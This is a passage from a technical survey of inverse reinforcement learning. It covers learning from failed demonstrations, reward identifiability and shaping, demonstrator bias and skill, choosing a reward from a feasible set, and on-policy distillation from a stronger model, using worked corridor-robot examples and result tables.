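Training on two successes for every failure gave errors of 0.72% for the block and 2.44% for the mug in the reward earned along the grasp. Bayesian IRL trained only on the successes had errors of 7.15% and 8.42%. Much of that gap is due to a weak baseline, because maximum entropy IRL, also trained without failures, had errors of 3.99% and 5.77%. The reward treated as true was built from the successful runs. It was highest where successful grasps had ended, lower along their paths and negative everywhere else. The errors therefore measure how closely the robot kept to the successful grasps,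 not how often it held on to the object.

### Staying away from bad behaviour as a whole

A learner can also avoid failed behaviour without identifying what caused the failure. Wu and Cao (2025), in *On-Policy Reinforcement Learning From Failure via Sparse Reward Densification*, did this for tasks whose reward comes too rarely to guide a beginner. A discriminator estimates D, the degree to which the learner's behaviour differs from the failures. At every step, the learner receives a multiple of ln D, which is about −0.1 when D is 0.9 and −2.3 when D is 0.1, so it gets feedback even when the task gives no reward. A bonus also favours actions that turn out better than expected.

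The failures came from a random policy, and people with a basic understanding of the tasks judged them. Wu and Cao tested the method on six simulated control tasks, with ten runs each. It scored 5,595 on the humanoid, compared with 3,018 for POfD, a method that uses expert demonstrations alongside the task reward, and 652 for GAIL. It scored 4,944 on the two-legged walker, compared with 3,366 for POfD. GAIL scored slightly higher than the method on Hopper. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that used neither failures nor demonstrations, did better on HalfCheetah and on a task in which the humanoid has to stand up.

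A humanoid that acts at random falls over almost at once, so behaving differently from it means staying upright. This probably explains why such crude failures helped with the humanoid but not with every task. The learner also practised by trial and error, which many robots can't safely do.

Hoang and colleagues tested their convex alternative to IRLF on learners that got no practice. Each learner received one expert run, ten bad runs and a large unlabelled pool, mostly from the same source as the bad runs but with 30 expert runs mixed in. On a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is the expert, the method averaged 94.1 over 18 datasets with the bad runs and 78.8 without them. An older method, simply adapted to use bad runs, scored 9.2.

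The improvement varied widely. In one robot-hand task the score rose from 34.5 to 92.1, while in another the learner had already reached the expert's level without the bad runs. Most of the benefit may come from sorting the pool, since ten labelled examples help the learner recognise which other runs to ignore. The bad runs were mostly random, mediocre or clumsy, so the result doesn't show that the method can isolate one mistake in an otherwise good run.

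### Estimating danger but copying only successes

A collision shows that a place is dangerous but not what the robot should have done there. In *Learning from Demonstration with Failure Awareness for Safe Robot Navigation*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (April 2026) therefore trained one network to estimate future reward from both successes and collisions, but had the policy copy only actions from successful runs. The policy weights each of these actions by exp(A), where A is how much more future reward the network estimates for the action than is usual in that state.

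Suppose a successful run passed between a person and a wall. If other runs collided there, the network might lower A from 0.5 to −0.5, which would reduce the weight of that action from 1.65 to 0.61. The policy would then copy other actions from successful runs more often. However, it can't learn an evasive move that appears in no successful run. The designer also has to write a reward for arrival, progress and collisions, and IRL is meant to avoid writing rewards by hand.

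Wang and colleagues trained on 200,000 recorded steps from a simulated robot, with nine steps from successful runs for every one from a collision. They tested 50 routes in each of three rooms, running each route three times.

| Training | Success | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning, successes only | 82.2% | 13.1% |
| Value-based method, successes only | 83.3% | 12.3% |
| Value-based method, all data mixed | 80.8% | 14.8% |
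| Collisions used only to estimate value | 85.3% | 10.9% |

The order fits the argument, but the differences are small compared with the variation between runs. Reliably detecting a fall in collisions from 12.3% to 10.9% would take about 7,800 test runs per method. Wang and colleagues also tried the policies on a wheeled robot and a four-legged one. Only the new method avoided both collisions and getting stuck, but the researchers reported the robots' paths rather than success rates.

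### Choosing the near misses

In *How to Utilize Failure Demo Data?* (May 2026), Miyamoto, Suzuki and Ogata asked which failures are worth keeping. They recorded 50 successful and 50 failed attempts to lift a cube with a simulated arm. Adding all the failures to ordinary ACT training raised the success rate only from 71.0% to 71.6%.

Their own version of ACT learns a small set of numbers for each recording that change where the network directs its attention. Training pushes the attention patterns of successes and failures apart. When the robot starts a new attempt, the network uses the numbers from the successful recording whose first image looks most similar. This raised the success rate to 74.2% with no failed recordings in the training data and to 77.8% with all 50.

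The same numbers can also be used to measure how similar a failure is to the successes. Miyamoto and colleagues replaced each failure's numbers with those of the successes and measured how much the attention changed. They then retrained with only ten failures.

| Ten failures added | Success |
|---|---|
| Most like the successes | 79.4% |
| Near the middle of the ranking | 78.6% |
| Chosen at random | 75.8% |
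| Least like the successes | 71.8% |

Each figure comes from training with five random seeds and testing each model 100 times. The random row also averages five different choices of failures. The difference between the top two rows is too small to mean much, but the failures least like the successes were clearly less useful. This agrees with the calculation for the door robot, in which the best failures differed from good behaviour only in the fault. The experiment covered one simple simulated task, so the ranking still needs to be tested on a real robot.

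### Finding the moment a run went wrong

A demonstration that narrowly fails still contains many correct actions, and discouraging all of them wastes what the demonstrator did well. In the dissertation *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments*, Islam (2026) describes CHALIDE, a method that looks for the point where a failed run departs from the strategies found in successful ones and discourages imitation only there. The dissertation's main experiments on failures use a related method, CCHAL, which weights every decision instead of searching for such points.

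The weight is an estimate of how much the decision contributed to the outcome, multiplied by the decision's criticality. Criticality compares what people did in the 15 most similar moments from successful cases with what they did in the 15 most similar moments from failed ones. Suppose a doctor can either treat a patient or wait. If doctors chose treatment in 12 of the 15 successful moments and 3 of the 15 failed ones, the criticality is 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, before rescaling. If they chose treatment in 12 of the 15 moments in both groups, it is 0, because the choice doesn't distinguish success from failure. CCHAL copies only the successful cases, then adjusts an inferred reward so that successful cases receive more reward than failed ones.

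Islam tested how well CCHAL predicted recorded decisions in one dataset from a tutoring program and three hospital datasets on septic shock, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The score is the Jaccard index, which measures the overlap between predicted and recorded actions and is 1 when they agree completely. THEMES is an earlier method that doesn't use failures.

| Dataset | THEMES | CCHAL | CCHAL without failures in the reward step |
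|---|---|---|---|
| Mayo Clinic | 0.744 | 0.794 | 0.540 |
| Christiana Care | 0.517 | 0.605 | 0.468 |
| MIMIC-III | 0.883 | 0.890 | 0.776 |
| Tutoring program | 0.617 | 0.633 | 0.623 |

The reduced version still uses the failures to calculate criticality, so the last column doesn't measure their full value. On the three hospital datasets, the reduced version also does much worse than THEMES, which has none of CCHAL's additions. Removing either of the other two additions causes a similar drop, so the parts seem to depend on one another in a way the experiment doesn't explain.

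Predicting what doctors did is also different from treating patients well. In one case, CCHAL recommended treatment 65 minutes after the patient arrived, about seven hours before the doctors gave any. The record can't show whether earlier treatment would have helped, and none of the study's policies was used to treat a patient.

In *CARF* (September 2026), Zhao, Du and colleagues tested learning from failures more directly on robot arms. They trained a network to estimate progress through a task, using successful runs and artificially spoiled copies of them. The network scores each 16-action sequence in a real failure by how much progress it makes. The policy learns to copy sequences that make clear progress and avoid those that set the task back, while training ignores the uncertain ones in between. Training stops pushing the policy away from a bad sequence once the policy predicts that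 sequence less accurately than the good ones, because the error could otherwise grow without limit.

| Task | Successes only | All failures mixed in | CARF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a block (simulated) | 38% | 32% | 48% |
| Put groceries in a cupboard (simulated) | 23% | 20% | 28% |
| Put an item in a drawer (simulated) | 62% | 53% | 69% |
| Hang up a mug (real) | 50% | 35% | 85% |
| Cooking sequence (real) | 55% | 45% | 70% |

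Each simulated figure comes from 100 runs and each real-world figure from 20. Several of the gains could be due to chance when taken separately, and the cooking result amounts to three extra successes, but all five go in the same direction. On the mug task, copying the good parts of failures raised success to 70%, avoiding the bad parts raised it to 60%, and doing both raised it to 85%.

The real failures were probably easier to use because the operator stopped as soon as the mistake became unrecoverable. The simulated robot carried on after its mistakes, so its later actions could look correct even though the task had already failed. CARF divides a task into stages based on when the gripper opens and closes, which may not suit tasks such as wiping a table.

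### Whether to use, filter or discard a failure

These experiments suggest the following procedure for anyone with a set of failed recordings:

1. Train on the successes alone and test the result. Keep the failures separate, because mixing them in as ordinary demonstrations lowered success on all five of Zhao and colleagues' tasks and in Wang and colleagues' rooms.
2. Find out why each run failed. Discard it if the recording doesn't show the cause, such as a faulty camera, or if people disagree about whether it failed. A slow or clumsy run that still achieved its goal is not a failure, and the learner can give it less weight instead, as *Hierarchical Apprenticeship Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations with Evolving Rewards* (2026) does with students' work.
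3. If an expert can safely demonstrate the task from the same starting point, record that first, as with the door robot at B.
4. If the moment of the mistake is clear, cut the recording there. Copy the useful part before it, train the policy to avoid the mistake itself, and discard what follows.
5. If the moment is unclear but the task has a simple penalty, such as one for collisions, use the run only to estimate danger. With IRLF, compare only the features involved in the fault, and check the learned weights for absurdities such as a reward for being close to people.
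6. If neither approach is possible, try the failures most like the successes and discard the rest. Very different failures are worth keeping mainly when there is a large unlabelled pool to sort.
7. Test the new policy against the one from step 1, from the same new starting positions, and count the specific fault as well as overall success. Keep the failures only if they help. Reliably detecting a rise in success from 70% to 80% takes about 290 runs per policy, while 20 runs are enough only for a jump as large as 50% to 90%.

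## Checking how much the inferred reward can be trusted

The door robot's reward has only two weights, so a designer can see whether one of them rewards walking. Nobody can read a neural network's reward that way, and a close match with the demonstrations doesn't prove the reward is right. Other rewards may fit the demonstrations equally well. The learner may also have a wrong model of how the demonstrator makes choices, or may treat several demonstrators as equally skilled when they are not. More demonstrations of the same kind may not fix these problems.

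### Different rewards, same behaviour

There is a simple recipe for changing a reward without changing the behaviour it leads to. Choose any number Φ(s) for each state, with zero for the end of the run, and replace the reward R by

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

In potential shaping without a discount, each state's number Φ is added to the reward on entering the state and subtracted on leaving it, so it cancels. The total reward for a run changes only by −Φ(start), which is the same for every route from that start.

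Suppose the true reward is −1 per step with c = 4.20, and Φ is −5 beside the person and zero everywhere else. The rewards for the three moves of the short route from A are then −6, −0.20 and −1 instead of −1, −5.20 and −1. Both versions add up to −7.20, so they predict the same behaviour. But in the shaped version, standing beside the person is penalised less than an ordinary step, and most of the penalty falls on the move before it.

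The difference matters when the environment changes. Suppose people in another building step back as the robot approaches, so that moving forward from A leads to an empty stretch of corridor. The short route's true total reward is now −3, which is better than the long route's −5. If the robot has stored the shaped reward by state and action, it still assigns −6 to the first move, so it values the short route at −8 and keeps taking the long one.

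Cao and colleagues worked out every reward that fits a given policy in the maximum causal entropy model. Pick any value v(s) for each state, and exactly one reward goes with it:

f(s, a) = λ ln π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′),

where λ is the temperature, which sets how random the demonstrator's choices are. A grid with 100 cells and four actions has 400 rewards to find. The policy supplies only 300 independent numbers, because the four probabilities in each cell must add up to 1. That leaves 100 free numbers, one for each cell. Setting all of them to zero gives a strange but valid answer for the door, in which the demonstrator simply likes the first move of the long route (−0.11) better than that of the short one (−2.30) and cares about nothing afterwards.

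In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) compared how ambiguous the reward remains with different kinds of demonstrator, even with unlimited data. A perfect demonstrator leaves the most ambiguity, because the recordings show which actions are best but not by how much, and they give almost no information about states the demonstrator never enters. If the demonstrator makes random mistakes, and makes worse ones less often, only two ambiguities remain. One is potential shaping. The other arises when an action can have several outcomes, because behaviour depends only on their average reward, so the learner can't tell which outcome was the bad one.

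The narrow gap from the earlier example shows how dangerous this can be. Half the time the person steps aside, for a reward of 0, and half the time the robot collides with them, for −10. Swapping the two numbers leaves the average at −5, so a reward that gives −10 when the person steps aside and 0 for a collision fits the recordings just as well. In a building where people step aside only one time in ten, the gap is really worth −9, but under the swapped reward it is worth −1, which is better than the −3 for waiting. A robot using the swapped reward takes the gap 88% of the time and collides with someone in nine out of ten attempts.

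Skalse and colleagues proved a general version of this. Wherever the new dynamics differ from the old ones, one can choose any values for the actions, and some reward will produce them while still fitting the old behaviour perfectly. The result requires a reward that can depend on the next state. A designer can rule out the swap by restricting the reward to a few features and requiring collisions to count as negative. The ambiguity usually does no harm when planning in the original environment, because all the fitting rewards lead to the same best behaviour there.

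One way to test for ambiguity is therefore to check whether each important decision in the new environment has the same best action under every reward that fits the demonstrations. In the door example, the best action at B depends on which of the fitting rewards is used.

### Watching the demonstrator somewhere else

Shaping depends on the dynamics and the discount factor, so a second environment can reveal it. For example, a demonstrator might have the same preferences but be less patient, giving each later step half the weight of the one before. This person would take the long route from A 87% of the time under the true reward and 99% of the time under the shaped reward. A few dozen recordings would probably be enough to distinguish the two rewards, although both predict exactly 90% for a patient demonstrator.

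With two environments, the formula of Cao and colleagues must give the same reward in both. On the grid with 100 cells and four actions, this produces 400 equations for 200 unknown values. If the equations determine these values up to a constant, they also determine the reward up to a constant, which doesn't affect behaviour in the endless tasks that Cao and colleagues studied. The two environments have to differ enough for this, and if they are nearly alike, small errors in the estimated action probabilities can become large errors in the reward. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the exact condition for two experts, including when they share an environment and differ only in their discount factors.

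An experimenter who controls the environment can choose environments in which the expert's behavior reveals more about the reward. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) shows that a small number of environments is enough to identify the reward if the experimenter can design them freely. If the experimenter has to choose from a limited set, picking the most informative environment each time comes close to the best possible selection.

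Discount factors are harder to use because a person's patience can't be measured directly. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) tested the case where they are unknown. In a toy problem with two experts, every pair of discount factors on a fine grid allowed some reward that reproduced both experts' behaviour. About 40% of those rewards did badly on new tasks. With the full set of experts in each test problem, only the true discount factors allowed a reward that reproduced all the experts' behaviour.

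Sometimes the recordings show that an outcome is bad but not how bad. If c is 10, the demonstrator takes the short route from A about once in 3,000 runs, and if c is 100, the demonstrator almost never takes it. A hundred recordings would look the same in both cases. Hanslope and Aitchison (2023), in *Imitating careful experts to avoid catastrophic events*, suggest looking at how careful people are. In their small grid world, which has a cliff along one edge, a player can choose to take extra care on each move. At care level k, the move goes as intended with probability 1 − 2^(−k), and each additional level adds the same penalty.

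Each extra level of care halves the chance of a slip. If every slip meant a fall, a player who stopped at level 10 would be treating a fall as between 1,024 and 2,048 times as bad as the penalty for one level. Without the care signal, a maximum entropy method badly underestimated how bad falling off the cliff was, even after 10,000 simulated runs. With the signal, ten games played by one of the two researchers were enough to show that falling was disastrous, though the estimates varied a lot. The game displayed the care level on a bar, but in a real corridor the learner would have to infer it from something like the robot's speed.

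### What the demonstrator wants and how they choose

So far we have assumed that the learner knows how the demonstrator turns preferences into actions. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied what happens when the learner is wrong about this. Let f be the rule the learner assumes and g the rule the demonstrator follows. With enough data, the learner settles on a reward R̂ for which f(R̂) = g(R), where R is the true reward. The assumed rule is robust if R̂ always has the same optimal policies as R or, under a stricter definition, always ranks all policies in the same order as R.

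*Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) summarises the outcome as largely negative, because a wrong rule almost always produces a wrong reward. Assuming that mistakes are random, as is common, leads to the right optimal policies only if the demonstrator takes the best action more often than any other. That would be enough for the door robot at A, but the choice at B depends on the size of c.

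The inferred c can be much too small if the demonstrator is in a hurry. Suppose the demonstrator gives each step only a fifth of the weight of the one before, so being beside the person one step later counts for little. To still take the long route in 90% of runs, the demonstrator must have a c of about 11. A learner that assumes a patient demonstrator still infers 4.20, and predicts the detour at B in 55% of runs. A patient demonstrator with a c of 11 would take that detour in 99.9% of runs.

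Whether the hurry is a mistake that the robot should correct or part of what the person wants is a different kind of question. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that behaviour can't answer it. They describe a person as a reward plus a planner, meaning whatever process turns that reward into actions. For any reward at all, some planner produces the observed behaviour. A person who always takes the long route could be any of these:

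| What the person wants | How the person chooses |
|---|---|
| to keep away from people | well |
| to brush past people | always picks the worst way to get it |
| to make exactly the moves they made | takes whatever is most rewarding right now |
| nothing | follows a fixed habit |

Watching the person at B, or in ten other buildings, doesn't help tell the first two rows apart. They predict the same behaviour everywhere, because reversing both the reward and the planner cancels out. If nothing is known about the planner, then whatever policy the machine follows, its loss is at least half of the largest possible loss under some reward that fits the behaviour.

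Scientists usually deal with such cases by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Applying the planner to the reward gives the behaviour. A program for the pair is therefore almost a program for the behaviour, and no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself.
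2. The last two rows of the table can be built from the behaviour in a few lines of code, so they are about as simple as any explanation can be.
3. The second row needs only two extra minus signs compared with the first, so simplicity can't tell them apart.
4. A sensible account of a real person has to include the size of each bias. In one well-known experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Such details make the sensible account longer than the absurd ones.

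The first three steps hold for any programming language in which the conversions are short. The condition is needed because someone could invent a language in which the right answer is the single character "0". The fourth step is a conjecture. The paper's evidence for it is that people disagree about what is rational, and sometimes change their minds when someone argues with them.

People work out each other's wishes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that people can do this because they share assumptions about what others are likely to want and which mistakes they tend to make, and that these assumptions don't come from observation alone. The designer who fixed the step cost at −1 made such an assumption. So the result doesn't rule out inferring rewards, but someone has to supply a judgement that the recordings don't contain.

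Christiano reaches a similar conclusion in the post *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. The "easy" problem is to find any reasonable approximation of what a person wants, given unlimited computing power and a complete table of what the person would do after any series of observations. Christiano thinks this problem is wide open. A perfectly accurate model of a person only allows a machine to copy that person. Doing better requires knowing which parts of the person's behaviour were mistakes, and accurate prediction doesn't provide that. Christiano thinks a simple model of human error is good enough for narrow tasks such as driving from one place to another, where people act more or less sensibly, but not for tasks such as designing a city.

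### Learning how people go wrong

If researchers know what a bias looks like, they can build it into the inference. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) did this by changing one part of the Bellman equation at a time. Lowering the discount factor models a short-sighted person, and shifting the transition probabilities towards good outcomes models an optimist. They simulated people with each bias in 20 random environments, each with ten states, two actions and 64 candidate rewards. The learner knew the bias and calculated the exact probability of every candidate reward.

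Seven of the eight kinds of irrationality made the reward easier to infer than perfect behaviour did, at least at some strengths. The door example helps show why. A perfect demonstrator takes the long route from A whenever c is above 2, so the recordings reveal nothing more about c. If the demonstrator makes occasional mistakes, the frequency of those mistakes indicates roughly how large c is. In a driving example, a sensible driver behaves the same way whether or not they like speed, but a short-sighted driver who likes speed pulls out to overtake.

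The same researchers found that treating a systematically biased person as merely error-prone could be worse than ignoring the demonstrations and keeping the initial guess about the reward. Assuming the right type of bias helped even when its assumed strength was not exact. However, all of these people were simulated, and a real person has many biases at once, including some that nobody has described.

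The demonstrators' biases can also be learned from data. In 2019, Shah and colleagues trained a network on pairs of known rewards and the resulting behaviour, so that it learned to plan with the demonstrators' biases. To infer a new demonstrator's reward, they adjusted the reward until the network reproduced that demonstrator's behaviour. Schwarzer and colleagues trained a network to predict the reward directly from behaviour, without a model of planning. One part of the network turned a few recordings of behaviour into a short code z for the task. Another part predicted the reward of any state s from s and z. Training minimised the squared difference between the predicted and true rewards.

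With unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible network, this method provably does as well as the demonstrations allow. This holds however badly the demonstrators perform, as long as new demonstrators behave like those in the training data. The main experiment used simulated robot arms and 1,280 training tasks, each with 100 recordings and 10,000 states labelled with their rewards. In one test, the demonstrator only reached towards the place where an object should go and never picked anything up. A robot trained on the inferred reward covered 82% of the distance to the goal on average, compared with 90% for one trained on the true reward. Behaviour cloning, GAIL and AIRL made no progress.

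The method needed many labels for such tasks. When the demonstrations circled the wrong spot, the pick-and-place score fell from 0.78 with the full set of labels to 0.02 with 100 labels for each of 80 tasks. Reaching for a target was easier, and the corresponding scores were 0.93 and 0.50. If the labelled states left out places the robot could reach, the inferred reward sometimes had false peaks there, and the robot moved toward them.

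Labelled rewards do answer Armstrong and Mindermann's objection, because the labels record what the demonstrators wanted, but the labels can be hard to write. In a simulator the reward is known, but for politeness in a corridor, somebody would have to score thousands of situations. If they could do that reliably, they might not need the demonstrations.

A developer without labels can still test the assumed model of the demonstrator. The developer can choose a reward, simulate people who pursue it in a hurry, too optimistically or out of habit, and run the usual inference on the simulated recordings. If the robot behaves acceptably under the inferred reward for every plausible bias, the result is fairly safe. If one bias makes the robot brush past people, the developer has to find out whether the real demonstrators have that bias. Predicting new recordings correctly is a weaker test, because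 every explanation in the table would predict them correctly.

### Several demonstrators, none of them perfect

Demonstrations often come from people with different levels of skill. If the learner pools them, it tends to infer that common actions are good, even when most of the demonstrators made the same mistake. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) instead ask for an upper limit ε on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best possible reward. They keep every reward function that is consistent with all the limits.

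Let d be the share of time, with later steps discounted, that a demonstrator spends on each state-action pair. The total reward, suitably scaled, is r · d. A reward r is feasible for this demonstrator if

max r · d̃ − r · d ≤ ε,

where the maximum is over all possible policies and d̃ is the corresponding share of time. The rewards must be non-negative and add up to 1, because otherwise the learner could meet any limit by making all of them tiny. The rewards that are feasible for every demonstrator make up the feasible reward set. The conditions are linear, so standard software can search the set without assuming any particular pattern of mistakes.

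For the door, we keep the step cost at 1 and measure the shortfall in reward per run. The demonstrator at A took the short route once in ten runs. If c is above 2, that run lost c − 2, so the average loss is 0.1(c − 2). If c is below 2, each of the nine long runs lost 2 − c, so the average loss is 0.9(2 − c). Limiting the average loss to 0.3 puts c between 1.67 and 5. If a second person demonstrates from B, takes the detour in eight runs out of ten, and has a limit of 0.4, the same calculation puts c between 3.5 and 6. Only values from 3.5 to 5 satisfy both limits.

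Adding a demonstrator can never enlarge the set of candidate rewards. Kim and colleagues also proved that the set must shrink if the new demonstrator's limit on lost reward is below α/n. Here n is the number of state-action pairs that earlier demonstrators visited, and α is the share of time the new demonstrator spends on other pairs. The proof uses a reward of 1/n on every pair visited so far and zero everywhere else. The earlier demonstrators are optimal under this reward, but the new one loses α/n. That is over the limit, so the new recordings rule the reward out. With 50 visited pairs and 20% of the time spent elsewhere, the limit has to be below 0.004. The rewards are also small, because they add up to 1.

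Two further results show when the remaining rewards are good enough. In both, the error is how much an ideal demonstrator could lose under the worst reward in the set. Both assume that the limits haven't excluded the true reward.

The simpler bound applies if some mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost like the ideal demonstrator. The error is then at most the total difference between how the mixture and the ideal demonstrator spend their time, plus the mixture's average limit. If the difference is 0.1 and the average limit is 0.02, the error is at most 0.12.

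The learner can also rule out every seriously wrong reward without a demonstrator who is close to ideal, as long as each such reward conflicts with what is known about at least one demonstrator. Suppose one person's total is known to be almost exactly 0.3 below the ideal demonstrator's under a correct reward. A wrong reward that raises the ideal demonstrator's total by more than this person's would widen the gap beyond 0.3, so the learner can reject it. Demonstrations from people who are each good at a different part of the task can together rule out all the bad rewards, but only if the learner knows almost exactly how far each person falls short of the ideal.

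Kim and colleagues tested the method on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 shortcut portals. In one set-up, each new demonstrator knew one more portal than the last. In the other, each knew a single portal that no other demonstrator knew. The table shows how much an ideal demonstrator loses under the inferred reward, averaged over 20 maps.

| Demonstrators | Method | With 1 | With 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increasing knowledge | Feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
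| Increasing knowledge | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| One portal each | Feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| One portal each | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

When each demonstrator knew only one portal, adding demonstrators hardly improved maximum entropy IRL, because at each portal 19 out of 20 demonstrators walked past. The feasible-set method combined what the demonstrators knew. It also benefited from its rule for choosing among the remaining rewards, which favoured those that separated the demonstrators most clearly from a poor baseline policy.

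They also adapted the method to a small language model and arithmetic problems that require up to five software tools. Each of the five demonstrators could use one tool and made dummy calls to the others. The learned scores preferred the correct answer to a nearly correct one in 64% of cases with one demonstrator and 75% with all five. Maximum entropy averaged 32%, which is worse than guessing. This comparison tests the scores and doesn't show how well a model trained on them would do.

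### Who decides how good each demonstrator is

In the grid experiment every demonstrator had the same limit of 0.1, so the method didn't need a separate limit for each. But a limit that is too low can exclude the correct value without any warning. If the true c at the door is 5.5, the demonstrator at A lost 0.35 per run, which is more than the stated limit of 0.3. A limit of 0.1 would have allowed only values up to 3, which contradicts the recordings from B. The set of possible values would then be empty, and the designer would notice the problem.

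Kim and colleagues suggest starting with generous limits and tightening them while watching performance on a validation test. But that test needs a measure of good performance, which the reward was supposed to provide. A supervisor's ratings or a count of collisions might work. Grading a person's skill is often easier than writing a reward, but it adds another judgement that doesn't come from the recordings.

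Beliaev and Pedarsani (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, estimate skill from the recordings instead. They assume that each person follows the true reward plus a personal bias, with more or less random error, and they fit the reward, biases and error levels together. More consistent demonstrators get more weight. This can identify someone who is erratic or whose habits differ from everyone else's, but not a bias that everyone shares, because adding something to the true reward and subtracting it from every personal bias leaves the predictions unchanged. For example, if every operator drives too close to people, the inferred reward will include that closeness as part of the task.

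Two useful tests are leaving out one demonstrator at a time and doubling or halving the limits. If the robot's choice at B changes when one person's recordings are left out, the designer should find out how good that person is at the task before trusting the result.

### Choosing one reward from the set

The robot still has to act, even though different values of c from 3.5 to 5 lead to different conclusions about B. In *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) sort the existing approaches into three groups, and each gives a different answer in this example.

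Many methods return the first reward they find that fits the demonstrations. If that reward sets c to 3.5, the robot takes the short route past the person. A cautious method minimises the worst expected loss. The detour loses 0.5 if c is 3.5, and the short route loses 1 if c is 5, so the robot takes the detour with probability 2/3, which limits its worst expected loss to 0.33. A method that minimises the average loss always takes the detour, because the average c is 4.25.

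Averaging is convenient because total reward is linear in the reward function, so the policy with the smallest average loss is the best policy for the average reward, called the centroid. Lazzati and Metelli derived formulas for this centroid and a way to estimate it from recordings.

The average depends on how the designer weights the candidates, and equal weights are not neutral. Giving every c from 0 to 10 the same weight, as in the earlier Bayesian example, gives the detour a 60% chance of being right before anyone has recorded a demonstration. Lazzati and Metelli choose weights that make every fixed policy equally likely in advance. This removes one hidden preference, but a designer who knows that hitting someone is far worse than walking four extra steps does better to use that knowledge than to be neutral.

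### Before the robot uses the reward

Three practical checks will catch many bad rewards, and they also work when the reward is a neural network.

1. **Train a new policy in a changed environment.** Keep the reward fixed, move the person, block a route or make the wheels slip, and start again with an untrained robot. The reward that Finn and colleagues learned for pouring almonds failed this kind of check. A real change of building is a better test than new random numbers in the same simulator.
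2. **Fit several rewards and compare what they lead to.** Vary the starting weights, the assumed patience and consistency of the demonstrator, and the selection of recordings. Don't compare the rewards number by number, because shaping can make equivalent ones look different. Compare the routes in the places where the robot will work. Two of the earlier solutions for the door matched at A but gave very different predictions at B. Where the fits disagree, ask for a demonstration, or let a person decide. Agreement is only weak evidence if all the fits share the same wrong assumption.
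3. **Search for high-scoring behaviour that no demonstrator showed.** Let a planner maximise the reward without any other instructions, and watch the result. With the door robot's weights of −0.44 for closeness and 0.88 for each step, it never goes to the door at all. A hundred steps around an empty room earn 88, while the long route earns 4.4. The same search finds the false peaks that Schwarzer and colleagues saw in places without labels. Unfamiliar behaviour isn't always wrong, since finding a better route is one reason to infer a reward in the first place, so a person has to look at what the planner found and say whether anyone would want it.

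## Learning from a stronger AI model

A demonstrator can also be a general AI model that is better at the task than the learner. Researchers call this distillation, with the stronger model as the teacher and the learner as the student.

Demonstrations from a model are cheap. In *Open Distillation of Hereditary Traits*, Conmy (2026) paid about $3 for a model's answers to 20,000 prompts and $30 to train another model on them. A teacher model can also act in any state the developer chooses, which a person could only do slowly. For example, the developer can give it a half-finished answer, even a bad one, and see how it continues.

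A developer who runs the teacher can also read the probability it gives to every possible next token. Ten recordings from A weren't enough to tell whether the demonstrator took the long route with a probability of 0.9 or 0.8, but the developer can read such a figure from the teacher with one query. Companies that sell access to a model don't always reveal these probabilities, so a developer may have to work from the text alone.

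### Copying answers and matching probabilities

In the simplest procedure, behaviour cloning, the teacher answers a set of prompts and the student trains on the answers as it would on answers written by people. Each answer contains only the tokens the teacher happened to produce.

If the probabilities are visible, the student can match them at every position in the teacher's text. The usual loss is the forward KL divergence,

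KL(teacher ‖ student) = Σ p_T(v) ln [p_T(v) / p_S(v)],

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary, and p_T and p_S are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to it. As Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* explains, training on sampled answers pursues the same objective on average. Matching the probabilities removes the noise that comes from sampling.

Both procedures train the student only in situations that the teacher reaches, so its errors can compound.

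### Grading what the student writes

On-policy distillation borrows DAgger's remedy of having the expert judge the states that the learner reaches. Thinking Machines Lab's version works as follows:

1. Train the student on a stronger model's answers until it is reasonably competent.
2. Have the student answer a batch of prompts.
3. Run the teacher over each answer once to get the probability it gives to each token the student wrote.
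4. Score each token with ln p_T − ln p_S.
5. Take a reinforcement learning step with these scores as the reward, and return to step 2.

A token scores −3.0 if the student gave it a probability of 0.6 and the teacher gives it 0.03, and +1.4 if the student gave it 0.2 and the teacher gives it 0.8. Reinforcement learning on maths problems usually gives a whole answer one score for being right or wrong, so a score for every token is much more informative.

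Averaged over the student's own choices, the score is the negative of the reverse KL divergence,

KL(student ‖ teacher) = Σ p_S(v) ln [p_S(v) / p_T(v)],

so raising the scores brings the student closer to the teacher. Calculating the sum exactly requires the teacher's probability for every token in the vocabulary at every position. *DIAL-OPD* (2026) notes that moving and storing all these numbers is costly, while scoring only the token the student wrote takes one number per position. *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (2026) uses a compromise, the 16 tokens that the student considers most likely. A student can also have several specialist teachers, with each question going to the teacher for its subject, as *Do We Really Need KL Divergence for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes.

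### What each direction does to the student

If the student can match the teacher perfectly, both divergences are zero. A smaller student often can't, and then the direction matters. Suppose the person stands in the middle of the corridor again, and the teacher passes on the left or the right about equally often. Two imperfect students might behave like this:

| | Left | Right | Straight ahead | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
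|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 49.5% | 49.5% | 1% | | |
| Student that spreads out | 35% | 35% | 30% | 0.31 | 0.78 |
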